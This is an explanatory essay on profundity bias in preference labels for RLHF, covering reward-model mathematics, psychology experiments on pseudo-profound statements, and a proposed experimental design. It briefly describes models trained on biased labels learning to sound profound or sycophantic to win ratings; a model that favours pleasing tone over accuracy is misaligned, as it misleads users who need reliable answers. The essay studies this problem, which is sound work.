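# Profundity bias in human preference ratings of language models

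## How preference labels train a model, and what profundity bias means

Companies train chatbots partly on people's choices. A person reads two responses to the same question and picks one, and many thousands of these choices shape how the chatbot writes. Profundity bias is a tendency to pick the response that sounds deeper when it says no more, or is no more accurate, than the other.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what regular exercise does for health. One response is, "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk." (Visceral fat is the fat around the organs.) Another is, "To move is to enter a dialogue with your own vitality, and in that dialogue the body recovers its forgotten wholeness." The first is an example of a specific answer from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of the surface habits that sway automatic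 scoring. The second, which sounds deep, was invented for comparison.

Suppose a rater, a person who compares or scores model responses, picks the deep-sounding one. She may have believed it taught her something, enjoyed the sentence, mistaken its style for expertise, or skimmed both responses and clicked. The preference label is the same in every case because it records only which response she chose.

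### From a choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method for training a model on such labels. Its standard form goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used a screening test to hire 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good responses. The team then trained GPT-3, which previously only continued text, to answer questions by imitating those demonstrations.

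The team then sampled several responses from its models for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the number at four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for the kind of response that raters tended to choose.

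In the last step, the language model wrote responses to another set of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This set had no human labels, so the training relied on whatever the reward model had learned from the contractors' choices, good or bad. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score is only a proxy for what people want.

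To fit the reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two responses to the same prompt, and P is the probability that a rater chooses A. r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives the responses, given the prompt. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

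The formula assumes that every item has a positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the item's score, and dividing top and bottom by e^(r(A)) gives the logistic form. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change the probabilities. If two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters choose each one half the time. If A leads by one point, they choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two, about 88%.

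In training, developers already know which response raters chose, and they look for scores that make those choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the reward model's loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is about 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Minimizing the loss therefore raises the scores of responses with whatever features distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones.

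Suppose many pairs of responses differ only in tone, and raters choose the deeper-sounding version 60 times in 100. The score gap that best fits those choices is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.4 points. Sounding deep then adds a fixed bonus to the score, and because training favours higher scores, a small preference in the labels can grow into a larger one in the model. The gap would be the same whether every rater slightly preferred depth or six in ten loved it and the rest strongly disliked it.

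The formula has no term for truth. Accuracy raises r to the extent that raters notice and value it, and the same is true of any other quality they respond to. Lambert points out that the "chosen" response is often not correct, since raters only preferred it to the alternative and both may be wrong. Labels can also lose information about how strongly raters preferred a response. Early projects had raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the marks to a win or loss. Meta used the margin of preference in training its Llama 2 models, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

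Direct preference optimization, a later method, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, so any bias in the pairs still affects the model. Much recent training also uses tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, where a wrong proof gets no reward however wise it sounds. Preference labels matter most for tasks that lack such a check, including explanations, advice, and many other questions.

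### Where language models do the choosing

Human labels are expensive, and many teams now get some or all of theirs from an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores responses in place of a person. The developer gives the judge a question, two responses and written instructions, and records its verdict as a preference label or as a point on a leaderboard. According to Lambert, machine-made preference data works about as well as human data in academic experiments, but the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage, and the mix of the two behind the latest models is not public.

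An LLM judge may also favor depth because of its prompt. A widely used prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, lists "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" as factors to consider. "Depth" probably means thoroughness here, but the prompt doesn't define it. The prompt also includes instructions to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants, but none to ignore tone. Evidence about LLM judges is therefore not necessarily evidence about people. A model trained on a judge's labels could learn to sound profound even if no human rater liked that.

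### What counts as profundity bias

A response like the one about vitality and wholeness combines vagueness with a deep tone. A vague response makes broad claims instead of specific ones that somebody could check. A deep tone comes from abstraction, metaphor and hints of hidden significance. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone, as four answers to the exercise question show.

| | Specific | Vague |
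|---|---|---|
| **Plain tone** | "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk." | "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." |
| **Deep tone** | "As you move, the body lays down an old burden: the fat around the organs shrinks, inflammation eases, and the shadow of diabetes recedes." | "To move is to enter a dialogue with your own vitality, and in that dialogue the body recovers its forgotten wholeness." |

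The plain-toned answers both come from Bharadwaj and colleagues. Their vague one reads like a general information leaflet because they instructed a language model to sound comprehensive and to touch on many aspects of a topic without going into detail on any. They suggest that raters may accept such text because vague statements are harder to prove wrong. The same could be true of profound-sounding text, but a liking for breadth differs from a liking for depth, and results on vagueness apply to only one part of profundity bias.

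The definition covers two situations. In the first, both responses carry the same information, as in the left-hand column. Picking the deep-sounding version doesn't harm the user on that occasion, but the label still adds to the score for tone. In the second, the deep-sounding version carries less information or contains an error, so picking it also leaves the user with a worse answer. If the deep-sounding version is more accurate, choosing it isn't evidence of bias. A single choice can't establish the bias either, because it is a tendency that shows only over many pairs.

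Profundity bias is easy to confuse with several other preferences. A preference for length rewards extra words, whatever their tone. A preference for confidence rewards sounding certain, which a blunt one-line answer can do without any depth. A preference for jargon rewards technical vocabulary, such as the claim that exercise "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization", which a specialist could decode and check. A preference for flattery rewards agreeing with the user or praising the question.

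Layout also affects ratings. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models all strongly favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. In any real pair of responses, such preferences are hard to separate from a preference for tone. Both deep-toned answers in the table are longer than their plain counterparts, so a rater who just likes long answers would choose them too.

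### When a taste for depth is no mistake

People sometimes want writing that is deep, or at least sounds deep. Resonance may be most of what a reader wants from a poem. A condolence message that lists verifiable facts about bereavement has failed, and someone who starts a conversation about whether life has a purpose may want an abstract idea to think about. Calling these preferences errors would mean judging all writing by the standards of an encyclopedia.

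Lambert argues more generally that style matters, and gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one calls the panic a normal reaction, then suggests a single practice run, picking the one or two points the audience should remember, and rest. Most people would prefer the warmer reply, but it is also more specific, so their preference is weak evidence about the effect of tone alone. The example supports Lambert's claim, but it also shows how easily good style and good content get mixed.

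Profundity bias becomes an error when the user needs accurate information or something to act on, such as which medicines interact, what a lease clause permits, or why a program crashes. For these requests, a response that sounds deep but says less is worse, even if the rater enjoyed reading it. Many requests are only partly of this kind. A person who asks how to get through the first months after a death may want consolation and also the name of the office that issues the death certificate.

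The data include both kinds of request. Of the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% asked the model to generate text, such as a short story about a bear at the beach, and 12.4% were open-ended questions. A reward model's score depends on the prompt as well as the response, so in principle it could be higher for resonance in an elegy but not in an answer about tax. That works only if the raters made the same distinction, and they often didn't write the prompts themselves. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged responses to prompts submitted by OpenAI's customers, so they had to guess what those customers wanted.

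### Speech that is indifferent to truth

Checking responses for accuracy would not fully solve these problems, because a statement can be true and still be what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. In *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that became a bestselling book in 2005, Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying by the speaker's indifference to the truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true and picks words for their effect on the listener, for instance to seem knowledgeable. Frankfurt thought bullshit did more harm than lying, because the liar at least still responds to the truth.

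Frankfurt's test depends on the speaker's attitude to truth, which a rater comparing two blocks of text can't see. It is also disputed whether a language model has such an attitude. The philosopher Gerald Cohen described a kind of bullshit that is easier to identify here, which he called "unclarifiable unclarity". This is text that seems coherent but that nobody can turn into a clear claim. A sincere person can produce it, so the test depends only on the words.

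Pseudo-profound statements, which psychologists use as test material, are of this kind. Each is a grammatical sentence built to seem deep without having a definite meaning, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." It would be odd to call this sentence false, because no observation would count against it. It doesn't specify which meaning, what beauty, or what would be different if the transformation didn't happen. The same is true of the line about vitality and wholeness. A careful rater could honestly say that line contains no factual error, so it would pass an accuracy check, as would the sentence about visceral fat.

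## Psychology experiments on profound-sounding statements

Several years before companies trained chatbots on preference labels, psychologists began to study why meaningless sentences can seem deep. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) reported what they believed were the first experiments on the question. They asked people to rate sentences a computer had assembled at random, then compared the ratings with those for sentences people had written to be meaningful.

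### Rating sentences that nobody meant

The random sentences came from two websites. One recombines words from the Twitter posts of Deepak Chopra, a doctor and bestselling writer on alternative medicine, producing sentences such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events." The other, the New Age Bullshit Generator, uses a list of profound-sounding words compiled by its author, Seb Pearce. One of its sentences contains the phrase "a self-aware blossoming of being". Both sites arrange the words into grammatical sentences that look like claims, although nobody meant anything by them.

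In the first study, 280 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada rated ten of these sentences. The researchers told the students that they wanted to know "how people experience the profound" and that the statements came from "relevant websites". They asked the students to think for a moment about what each statement might mean, and defined profound as "of deep meaning; of great and broadly inclusive significance". The scale ran from 1 to 5: not at all, somewhat, fairly, definitely and very profound.

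The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. Only 18% of the students averaged below 2, and 27% averaged above 3. Pennycook and colleagues concluded that the students had mostly failed to notice that the sentences were meaningless.

The average of 2.6 is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the five options describe the statement as profound to some degree, and somebody clicking at random would average 3. More than a third of the students failed a question meant to catch people who hadn't read the instructions, although the results were similar when those students were excluded. The instructions also gave the students some reason to expect profundity. To interpret the average, we need to know how similar people rate meaningful sentences.

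The later studies made that comparison and recruited participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The second study added ten of Chopra's real posts, which the researchers picked for their vagueness and didn't regard as typical of his work. The third added motivational quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and mundane sentences such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". The fourth used only random sentences and motivational quotations.

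| Study | Participants analysed | Pseudo-profound statements | Motivational quotations | Mundane sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 | 2.6 | – | – |
| 2 | 187 | 2.46 (random), 2.77 (Chopra's posts) | – | – |
| 3 | 114 | 2.72 (both kinds together) | 3.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 232 | 2.29 | 3.13 | – |

People rated the pseudo-profound statements below the motivational quotations and well above the mundane sentences, so they partly told the three kinds apart. The gap between quotations and pseudo-profound statements was 0.33 points in the third study and 0.84 in the fourth. It may have been smaller in the third study because the pseudo-profound set included Chopra's posts, which had scored higher than the random sentences. The third study's mundane sentences may also have made everything else look deeper, so Pennycook and colleagues dropped them from the fourth study to rule this out.

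The low score for mundane sentences was reasonable, since the one about newborn babies is not deep. But that sentence is true and clear, and a random string of abstract nouns scored more than a point higher than it. A rater who judged quality by depth would therefore sometimes prefer an empty sentence to an informative one. These experiments don't show that people judge quality this way, because nobody asked the participants which sentence was truer, more useful or better.

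### Who gives the highest ratings

Pennycook and colleagues mainly wanted to know why some people gave higher ratings than others. Their student participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of word problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one problem of this type, a patch of mould doubles in size every day and covers a loaf of bread in 40 days, and the test-taker has to work out how long it took to cover half. The tempting answer is 20 days, but the correct answer is 39.

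Students who did better on this test gave the random sentences lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.33. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The correlation with vocabulary was −0.37, and with numerical skill only −0.13. In the later studies, which used a broader set of reasoning problems, the correlations with reasoning scores were −0.34, −0.33 and −0.21. People who believed in paranormal phenomena such as mind reading tended to give higher ratings, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.30 in the two studies that measured this belief.

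These correlations are modest. Reasoning scores accounted for about 4% to 12% of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation), so a company that hired raters for their reasoning skills would probably get slightly lower ratings for empty sentences. Some of the correlation may also come from people who give high ratings to whatever they are shown, since people who rated the random sentences as profound tended to rate the motivational quotations as profound too.

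Brogden (2020), in *Are we more receptive to bullshit when it comes from a source we trust?*, repeated the basic experiment for an undergraduate thesis that Pennycook supervised. She added real quotations from Jordan Peterson, a Canadian psychologist and self-help author, and random computer-generated sentences in his style. The 163 participants rated the random Chopra sentences 2.56 on average and his real quotations 2.84. The averages for Peterson were 2.26 and 2.67. Correlations between the ratings and Cognitive Reflection Test scores ranged from −0.34 to −0.41, close to the original result.

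In Brogden's second study, 105 of 317 people rated the sentence "water is wet" as at least somewhat profound. She had included it to catch careless participants, and excluding the 105 didn't change her results. Their ratings are still a reason not to read too much into an average rating slightly above 2.

### Can a random sentence be profound?

Craig Dalton, a health researcher at the University of Newcastle in Australia, objected that the psychologists had decided in advance which sentences were empty. In *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me* (2016), he described reading one of them, "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for over a decade. She found it interesting, asked who had said it, and went on thinking about it after he told her that a computer had.

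Dalton gave the sentence a Buddhist reading, in which "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and contemplating wholeness can quiet them. He admitted that he couldn't literally interpret the sentence that participants had rated most profound, "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty," but said that it reminded him of Plato's forms and affected him anyway. He thought a reader should spend minutes or even months with such a sentence, as Zen students do with the question about the sound of one hand clapping. He suspected that people who gave high ratings might think in a more "Eastern" way, and that this counted as a failure under the psychologists' measures. He didn't defend every item, and said that one promising access to "the quantum soup itself" had no effect on him.

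The psychologists replied in *It's still bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2016). They agreed that readers could find meaning in the sentences, and said their study had assumed this. But they followed Frankfurt in defining bullshit by how it is produced, so a sentence written without concern for truth is still bullshit, however much meaning readers find in it. They also argued that if random sentences were as likely to be meaningful as sentences written by people, participants should have rated the two alike, but they rated the motivational quotations higher.

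The psychologists then tested an idea that Dalton's argument suggested, though he hadn't proposed it. If high ratings came from skilful interpretation, good reasoners should give relatively high ratings to the sentences that are easiest to interpret. They took the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated random sentences from their second study and correlated the ratings of each set with reasoning scores. The correlation was −0.36 for the highest-rated sentences and −0.23 for the lowest-rated. Good reasoners were therefore least impressed, relative to everyone else, by the sentences rated most profound overall.

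This is good evidence that the high ratings did not come mostly from clever reading. It doesn't show that Dalton or his friend was wrong to value the sentence. He interpreted the words through Buddhist ideas, and a reader with a different background would have found a different meaning. That can be worthwhile as contemplation, but it doesn't help with a question about a lease, because the reader would have to supply the answer.

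Participants who rate a sentence as profound may be reporting partly that it made them think or moved them, and may not be claiming that it carries information. In *Delving into depth*, Cova, Schöpfer and Bezat (2024) asked people what they mean by "deep" and "profound". They described something meaningful that stimulates thought, helps people understand an important matter and so affects them emotionally. In earlier studies by Cova and others, people who felt more moved by a short statement also tended to rate it as deeper.

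People also read meaning into vague text when they judge its accuracy. In a demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them a supposedly personal profile. Every profile contained the same 13 general statements from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." Pennycook and colleagues recount that even the most sceptical student accepted eight of the statements, and that all the students called the test a good or perfect instrument. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

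Unlike the random sentences, Forer's statements had clear meanings, and many were probably true of most students. The students mistakenly took the statements as evidence that the test had revealed something about them in particular. Asking them whether the statements were accurate wouldn't have exposed this mistake, because a statement that fits nearly everybody can be accurate and still contain almost no information about any one person.

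### Famous names and the guru effect

Several experiments tested whether a sentence seems more profound when it is attributed to someone important. In *Who said it?*, Gligorić and Vilotijević (2020) presented pseudo-profound statements and meaningful quotations alone, under a famous author's name, or inside a short story. Each participant saw all three formats in the first study and only one in the second. A famous name made the pseudo-profound statements seem more profound, but its effect on meaningful quotations was inconsistent.

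The name attached to a statement can raise or lower how profound people find it. *The effect of source credibility on bullshit receptivity* (Ilić and Damnjanović, 2021) found that attributing pseudo-profound statements to credible authors raised their perceived profundity, while attributing them to authors with little credibility reduced it. *Hidden wisdom or pseudo-profound bullshit?* (Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues, 2021) compared admired speakers, such as the Dalai Lama, with less admired ones, such as Kim Kardashian, in two experiments with 571 people. People searched harder for meaning when the speaker was admired, but only in pseudo-profound statements, not in mundane or motivational ones. They also liked the admired speakers' statements more and judged them more profound.

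The anthropologist Dan Sperber had proposed an explanation in 2010, which he called the guru effect. He thought readers too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". A reader who can't work out what a passage means can decide that the writer had no good reason to be so obscure, and think less of him, or she can decide that the thought was too deep for plain words. The more she trusts the writer, the more natural the second conclusion becomes. She then counts the obscurity in the passage's favour when she should have counted it against the passage, even if she never arrives at an interpretation.

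The theory fits the results of Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues well. Readers don't need to search for hidden meaning in a clear sentence, so the speaker's reputation should matter most when the sentence is obscure. The theory fits the original experiments less well, because those sentences had no named author. Pennycook and colleagues suggested that the experiment itself might have a similar effect to a speaker's reputation, because people may assume that researchers wouldn't show them a statement unless somebody had meant something by it.

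Brogden found no sign that naming a source raised the ratings. In her second study, 157 people saw quotations from Chopra and Peterson with their names and 160 saw them without. Chopra's name made no difference, and Peterson's slightly lowered the ratings. Fans of either man rated his quotations higher than other people did, whether or not his name appeared. A flaw in the experiment may explain this. Brogden asked about the two men at the start to make sure participants knew of them, so people in the unnamed group could guess where the quotations came from.

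These effects matter less for preference labels if raters don't know which model wrote which response. But a response could still seem authoritative because of its style, for instance if it sounds like a sage or a professor, and none of these experiments tested style separately from a name.

### Irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless mathematics

Mentioning a respected science can also make a text seem more authoritative. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena, such as the "curse of knowledge" (people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it), each followed by a good or bad explanation. Each explanation came with or without a mention of the brain that was irrelevant to its logic. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience.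 Neuroscience experts found them no more satisfying, and in some cases less so.

Researchers who later pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications found the same effect, but it was small and varied considerably between experiments. It was stronger when each person saw versions with and without neuroscience than when each person saw only one. It was also stronger for ratings of satisfaction than for jury verdicts or judgements of how convincing a text was.

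It isn't clear why neuroscience makes explanations more attractive. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found in a study of 322 people that longer explanations were also more satisfying, so any experiment that adds a sentence about the brain has to separate the effect of its content from the effect of the added length. Technical vocabulary doesn't seem to be the cause, since "fMRI imaging" worked no better than "brain scans" in another of their studies.

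Pictures don't seem to be the cause either. A well-known experiment from 2008 suggested that a brain image made an accompanying article more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues failed to build on that finding, so they repeated the experiment ten times with nearly 2,000 people. They combined their results with the original data and concluded in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013) that an image had little or no influence. Farah and Hook reviewed the research in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (2013) and also found little support for the idea that brain images unduly sway readers.

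Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by equations. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees and asked them to rate the quality of two pieces of research from 0 to 100 based on their abstracts. One abstract described food sharing among fishers and hunters in the Torres Strait, and the other described how a criminal record affects job applications. He added a sentence with an equation to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and was supposed to describe "sequential effects", which neither abstract mentioned.

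On average the extra sentence raised an abstract's rating by 4.7 points. The increase was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, and 13.9 in a mixed group that included education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated abstracts with the sentence 1.3 points lower, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Only 16 participants had medical degrees, too few to judge the effect among them. Experience of reading research didn't reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

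Eriksson didn't test adding a sentence of non-mathematical nonsense, so some of the gain could have come from length. But the science graduates saw the same longer abstracts and didn't rate them higher, so length probably doesn't explain all of the gain. He also didn't test whether mathematical training itself made the difference, and people with science degrees may differ from others in many other ways.

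The results on neuroscience and mathematics show that people can give a text credit for something that adds nothing to it, especially outside their own field. Most raters judge responses on many subjects, so they will often be working outside their field, as Eriksson's humanities graduates were. However, these results concern technical content more than metaphor, abstraction or a deep tone.

### When difficult writing backfires

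Using more complex words can make a writer seem less intelligent, so obscurity does not always impress readers. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) reports that most undergraduates admit to making their vocabulary more complex in order to seem intelligent. He gave people simpler and more complex versions of texts and asked how intelligent the author was. In three experiments, readers thought less of the author when the words were more complex. This held for both good and bad essays, and regardless of the quality readers had expected.

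Oppenheimer's explanation was processing fluency, or how easily a person takes in a text. People often treat ease of reading as a sign of quality and blame the writer when reading is hard. In a further experiment he changed only the font, and people judged the author less intelligent when it was hard to read.

Oppenheimer's result is a serious problem for any claim that people simply prefer impressive language. It is also hard to reconcile with the guru effect, since readers who expect a text to be good should be more willing to forgive its difficulty. But it doesn't contradict the experiments on random sentences, because those participants judged the depth of a statement while Oppenheimer's judged the intelligence of an author, and people who rate a statement as deep may not rate its author as intelligent.

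The texts also differ. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" is easy to read, with four fairly familiar words and simple grammar, but it is hard to interpret. An essay full of needlessly long words is hard to read, though a patient reader can usually work out a plain meaning. Perhaps people judge a sentence to be profound when it is easy to read but hard to interpret, and less profound when it is hard to read. Brogden cites a 2019 finding by Brown and colleagues that fits this idea, in which people rated pseudo-profound statements as less profound when the presentation made them harder to read.

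The philosopher Bence Nanay, whose theory Cova and colleagues discuss, argues that the experience of profundity is the opposite of fluency. In his account, a profound work resists every straightforward interpretation but encourages the audience to keep trying. This is compatible with the view that fluency helps if he means that the work is hard to interpret, not that its words are hard to read. The experiments with long words and awkward fonts didn't separate these two kinds of difficulty.

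A feeling of insight may also affect judgements of truth. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed people factual claims in which one word was scrambled, so that they had to solve an anagram to read the whole claim. People rated claims as truer when they had solved the anagram, particularly if the solution came with a sudden "aha", and this happened even for false claims. They seem to have counted the pleasure of solving the puzzle as evidence, though it had nothing to do with whether the claim was right. Readers who find a meaning in a cryptic sentence may feel the same pleasure and think the sentence true because of it, but the anagram experiments didn't test this.

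### What lowers the ratings

The experiments offer a few hints about how to make people more sceptical, though most were designed to explain the ratings rather than change them. Ilić and Damnjanović found that attributing a statement to someone with little credibility made participants more sceptical of it. The effect was stronger among those who valued actively open-minded thinking, or looking for evidence against one's own views. But distrust of the source could make a rater mark down a true statement as readily as an empty one.

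Telling people to think doesn't seem to be enough. The original instructions asked participants to consider what each statement might mean, and they still gave the random sentences an average rating of 2.6. The experiments of Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues suggest that reflection can even make a statement seem more profound. When a pseudo-profound statement appeared to come from an admired speaker, people reasoned about it in ways the researchers scored as wiser, and also found it more profound. A person who assumes a sentence must mean something can use the extra time to invent a meaning.

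Asking people to explain a statement in plain words might work better, because a reader who tries to restate "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" may find that she can't. But Dalton explained that sentence at length in his essay and came away more impressed. A useful test, which none of these experiments ran, would compare people who must write an explanation with people who only give a rating, and then check whether different people's explanations agree. Pennycook and colleagues suggested that future research look for ways to protect people against empty statements.

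### From single sentences to pairs of responses

In the experiments on random sentences, participants scored each sentence for profundity. Raters who produce preference labels instead compare responses to a question. A person could score a sentence as very profound and still not want it from a chatbot.

Some kinds of empty statement are easier to spot when they are given as answers to a question. Someone who asks what exercise does for health will notice that "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" isn't an answer. But a language model's response is usually on topic and runs to several sentences or paragraphs, with real information mixed into the grand phrases, so a rater can't dismiss it as quickly as a random sentence. When a rater compares two responses, one grand line may make the whole response seem deep, or it may annoy the rater, who then prefers the other response.

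A rival response could weaken or strengthen a rater's preference for a vague answer, and it is hard to guess which. A specific answer could expose the vagueness of the one beside it, or it could look dull by comparison, as the mundane sentences did. The pooled research on neuroscience points towards the second possibility, because irrelevant material had a stronger effect when people could compare versions with and without it. Those experiments come closest to the rater's task, because participants judged explanations of a particular phenomenon. But the added material concerned the brain, and participants rated how satisfying each explanation was instead of choosing the one they would rather receive.

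## How to separate a taste for profundity from a judgement of accuracy

A rater may choose a deep-sounding response because she likes its tone, even though she knows the tone adds nothing. Or she may choose it because the tone makes its claims seem accurate. The second case is a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality changes the judgement of another.

Instructing raters to reward accuracy might improve the labels of a rater who knowingly rewards grand sentences. It would do little for a rater who mistakes a grand tone for accuracy, because she thinks she is already following the instruction.

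*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) draws a similar distinction for sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. A rater may favour the agreeing response because it feels supportive, even though she doesn't share the belief, or because she shares the belief and thinks the response is right.

A single preference question can't show whether a rater chose a response because it sounded profound or because they judged it more accurate, since the label records only the choice. Asking raters to explain their choices helps only if they know what influenced them. If a profound tone made the response seem more accurate to a rater (a halo effect), the rater will sincerely say they chose it for its accuracy.

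### Separate questions for separate groups

A better approach is to have three groups of people judge the same responses. To measure preference, the first group says which response it would rather receive. To measure perceived accuracy, the second group says whether the claims in each response are true, without being asked which response it likes. To measure true accuracy, a third group of specialists, given time and reference works, establishes which claims are true.

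One group of raters should choose the response they prefer and another should judge accuracy, because answering one question can affect the answer to the other. Raters who have just chosen a response have a reason to call it accurate, if only to be consistent. If they check the facts first, they will probably give accuracy more weight than usual when they choose.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group rate overall quality and another mark errors. They also checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The error judgements were still not fully reliable. The researchers deliberately included some responses that belonged to a different prompt, and raters marked these as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a poor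 first impression and then expected to find errors.

Suppose the specialists find the plain and deep-sounding versions equally accurate. If the second group agrees and the first group still prefers the deep-sounding version, taste is the likely explanation. If the second group thinks the deep-sounding version is more accurate, there is a halo effect on accuracy judgements. That doesn't prove the halo effect caused the choices, since raters could overrate a response's accuracy but choose it for some other reason.

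A fourth group of raters could be shown which claims are true before choosing, so that any remaining preference for the deep tone would be mostly taste. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024) describes experiments with suitable markings, in which true claims appeared in bold and underlined, false ones in crossed-out grey, and subjective statements in ordinary type. In an invented example, the deep-sounding version wins 58% of choices without the markings and 54% with them. Its lead over an even split falls from 8 points to 4 once raters know which claims are true, which suggests that much of the preference came from the deep version seeming more accurate.

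### The two-by-two design

So far both versions have been equally accurate. To learn whether tone can keep raters from noticing an error, researchers need to vary accuracy and tone separately, which takes four answers to each question. Here is an invented set for the question "Why do we have seasons?"

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | "Seasons happen because the Earth's axis tilts, so each half of the planet leans towards the sun for part of the year." | "Seasons happen because the Earth's orbit is oval, so the whole planet moves closer to the sun for part of the year." |
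| **Profound-sounding** | "The seasons are the secret of a tilted world: each half of the planet bows towards the sun for part of its long journey." | "The seasons are the secret of an oval path: the whole planet draws nearer to the sun for part of its long journey." |

The Earth comes slightly closer to the sun each January, but January is winter in the northern hemisphere, so distance can't be the cause of the seasons. All four answers are about the same length, and each gives one explanation. Raters see two of the four at a time, in random order, and choose one.

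A logistic choice model, the same kind that developers use to train reward models, can then estimate the effects. It gives each answer a score:

score = a × accurate + t × profound + h × (profound and inaccurate)

Each description in the formula equals 1 if it fits the answer and 0 if it doesn't. So a is the bonus for accuracy, t is the bonus for a deep tone, and h is any extra bonus for that tone when the answer is wrong. As in a reward model, the probability that a rater chooses one answer over another is σ applied to the difference between their scores.

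We need log-odds to convert choices back into scores. If an answer wins with probability p, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so an even split has log-odds of 0. Unlike percentages, log-odds can be added in this model.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the method. Raters prefer the profound version of an accurate answer to the plain version 58% of the time, so t = ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32. They prefer a plain accurate answer to a plain inaccurate one 75% of the time, so a = ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. If the effects of tone and accuracy add (h = 0), a profound inaccurate answer scores 1.10 − 0.32 = 0.78 lower than a plain accurate one, and raters should prefer the inaccurate answer 32% of the time.

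Now suppose that the profound but inaccurate answer wins 42% of the time against the plain, accurate one. The score gap is then only 0.32, and h, the extra value of a deep tone to an inaccurate answer, is about 0.45. A deep tone adds 0.32 points to an accurate answer and 0.78 to an inaccurate one. The model also predicts the result of a pairing that nobody tested. When both answers sound profound, the accurate one should win only 66% of the time, compared with 75% when both are plain. Raters would then be rewarding accuracy less when the tone is deep, which is what we would expect if a deep tone makes errors harder to notice.

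The 42% has another possible explanation. A writer who makes a false answer sound profound may also make the false claim so vague that there is little left to object to. Researchers should therefore check that the error survived the rewriting, and that the second group, which judges accuracy, missed it more often in the profound version.

The opposite result, exactly 32%, wouldn't rule out a halo effect either. If a deep tone makes true and false claims seem truer by the same amount, its whole effect goes into t, and we could distinguish it from taste only by looking at the accuracy judgements.

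Several studies have used parts of this design. Others have looked for the effects of style in existing labels, where nobody had controlled which claims came with which tone. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website that collects votes on chatbots' responses, says the influence of style on open-ended questions is hard to separate from genuine preference.

### Claims too vague to be false

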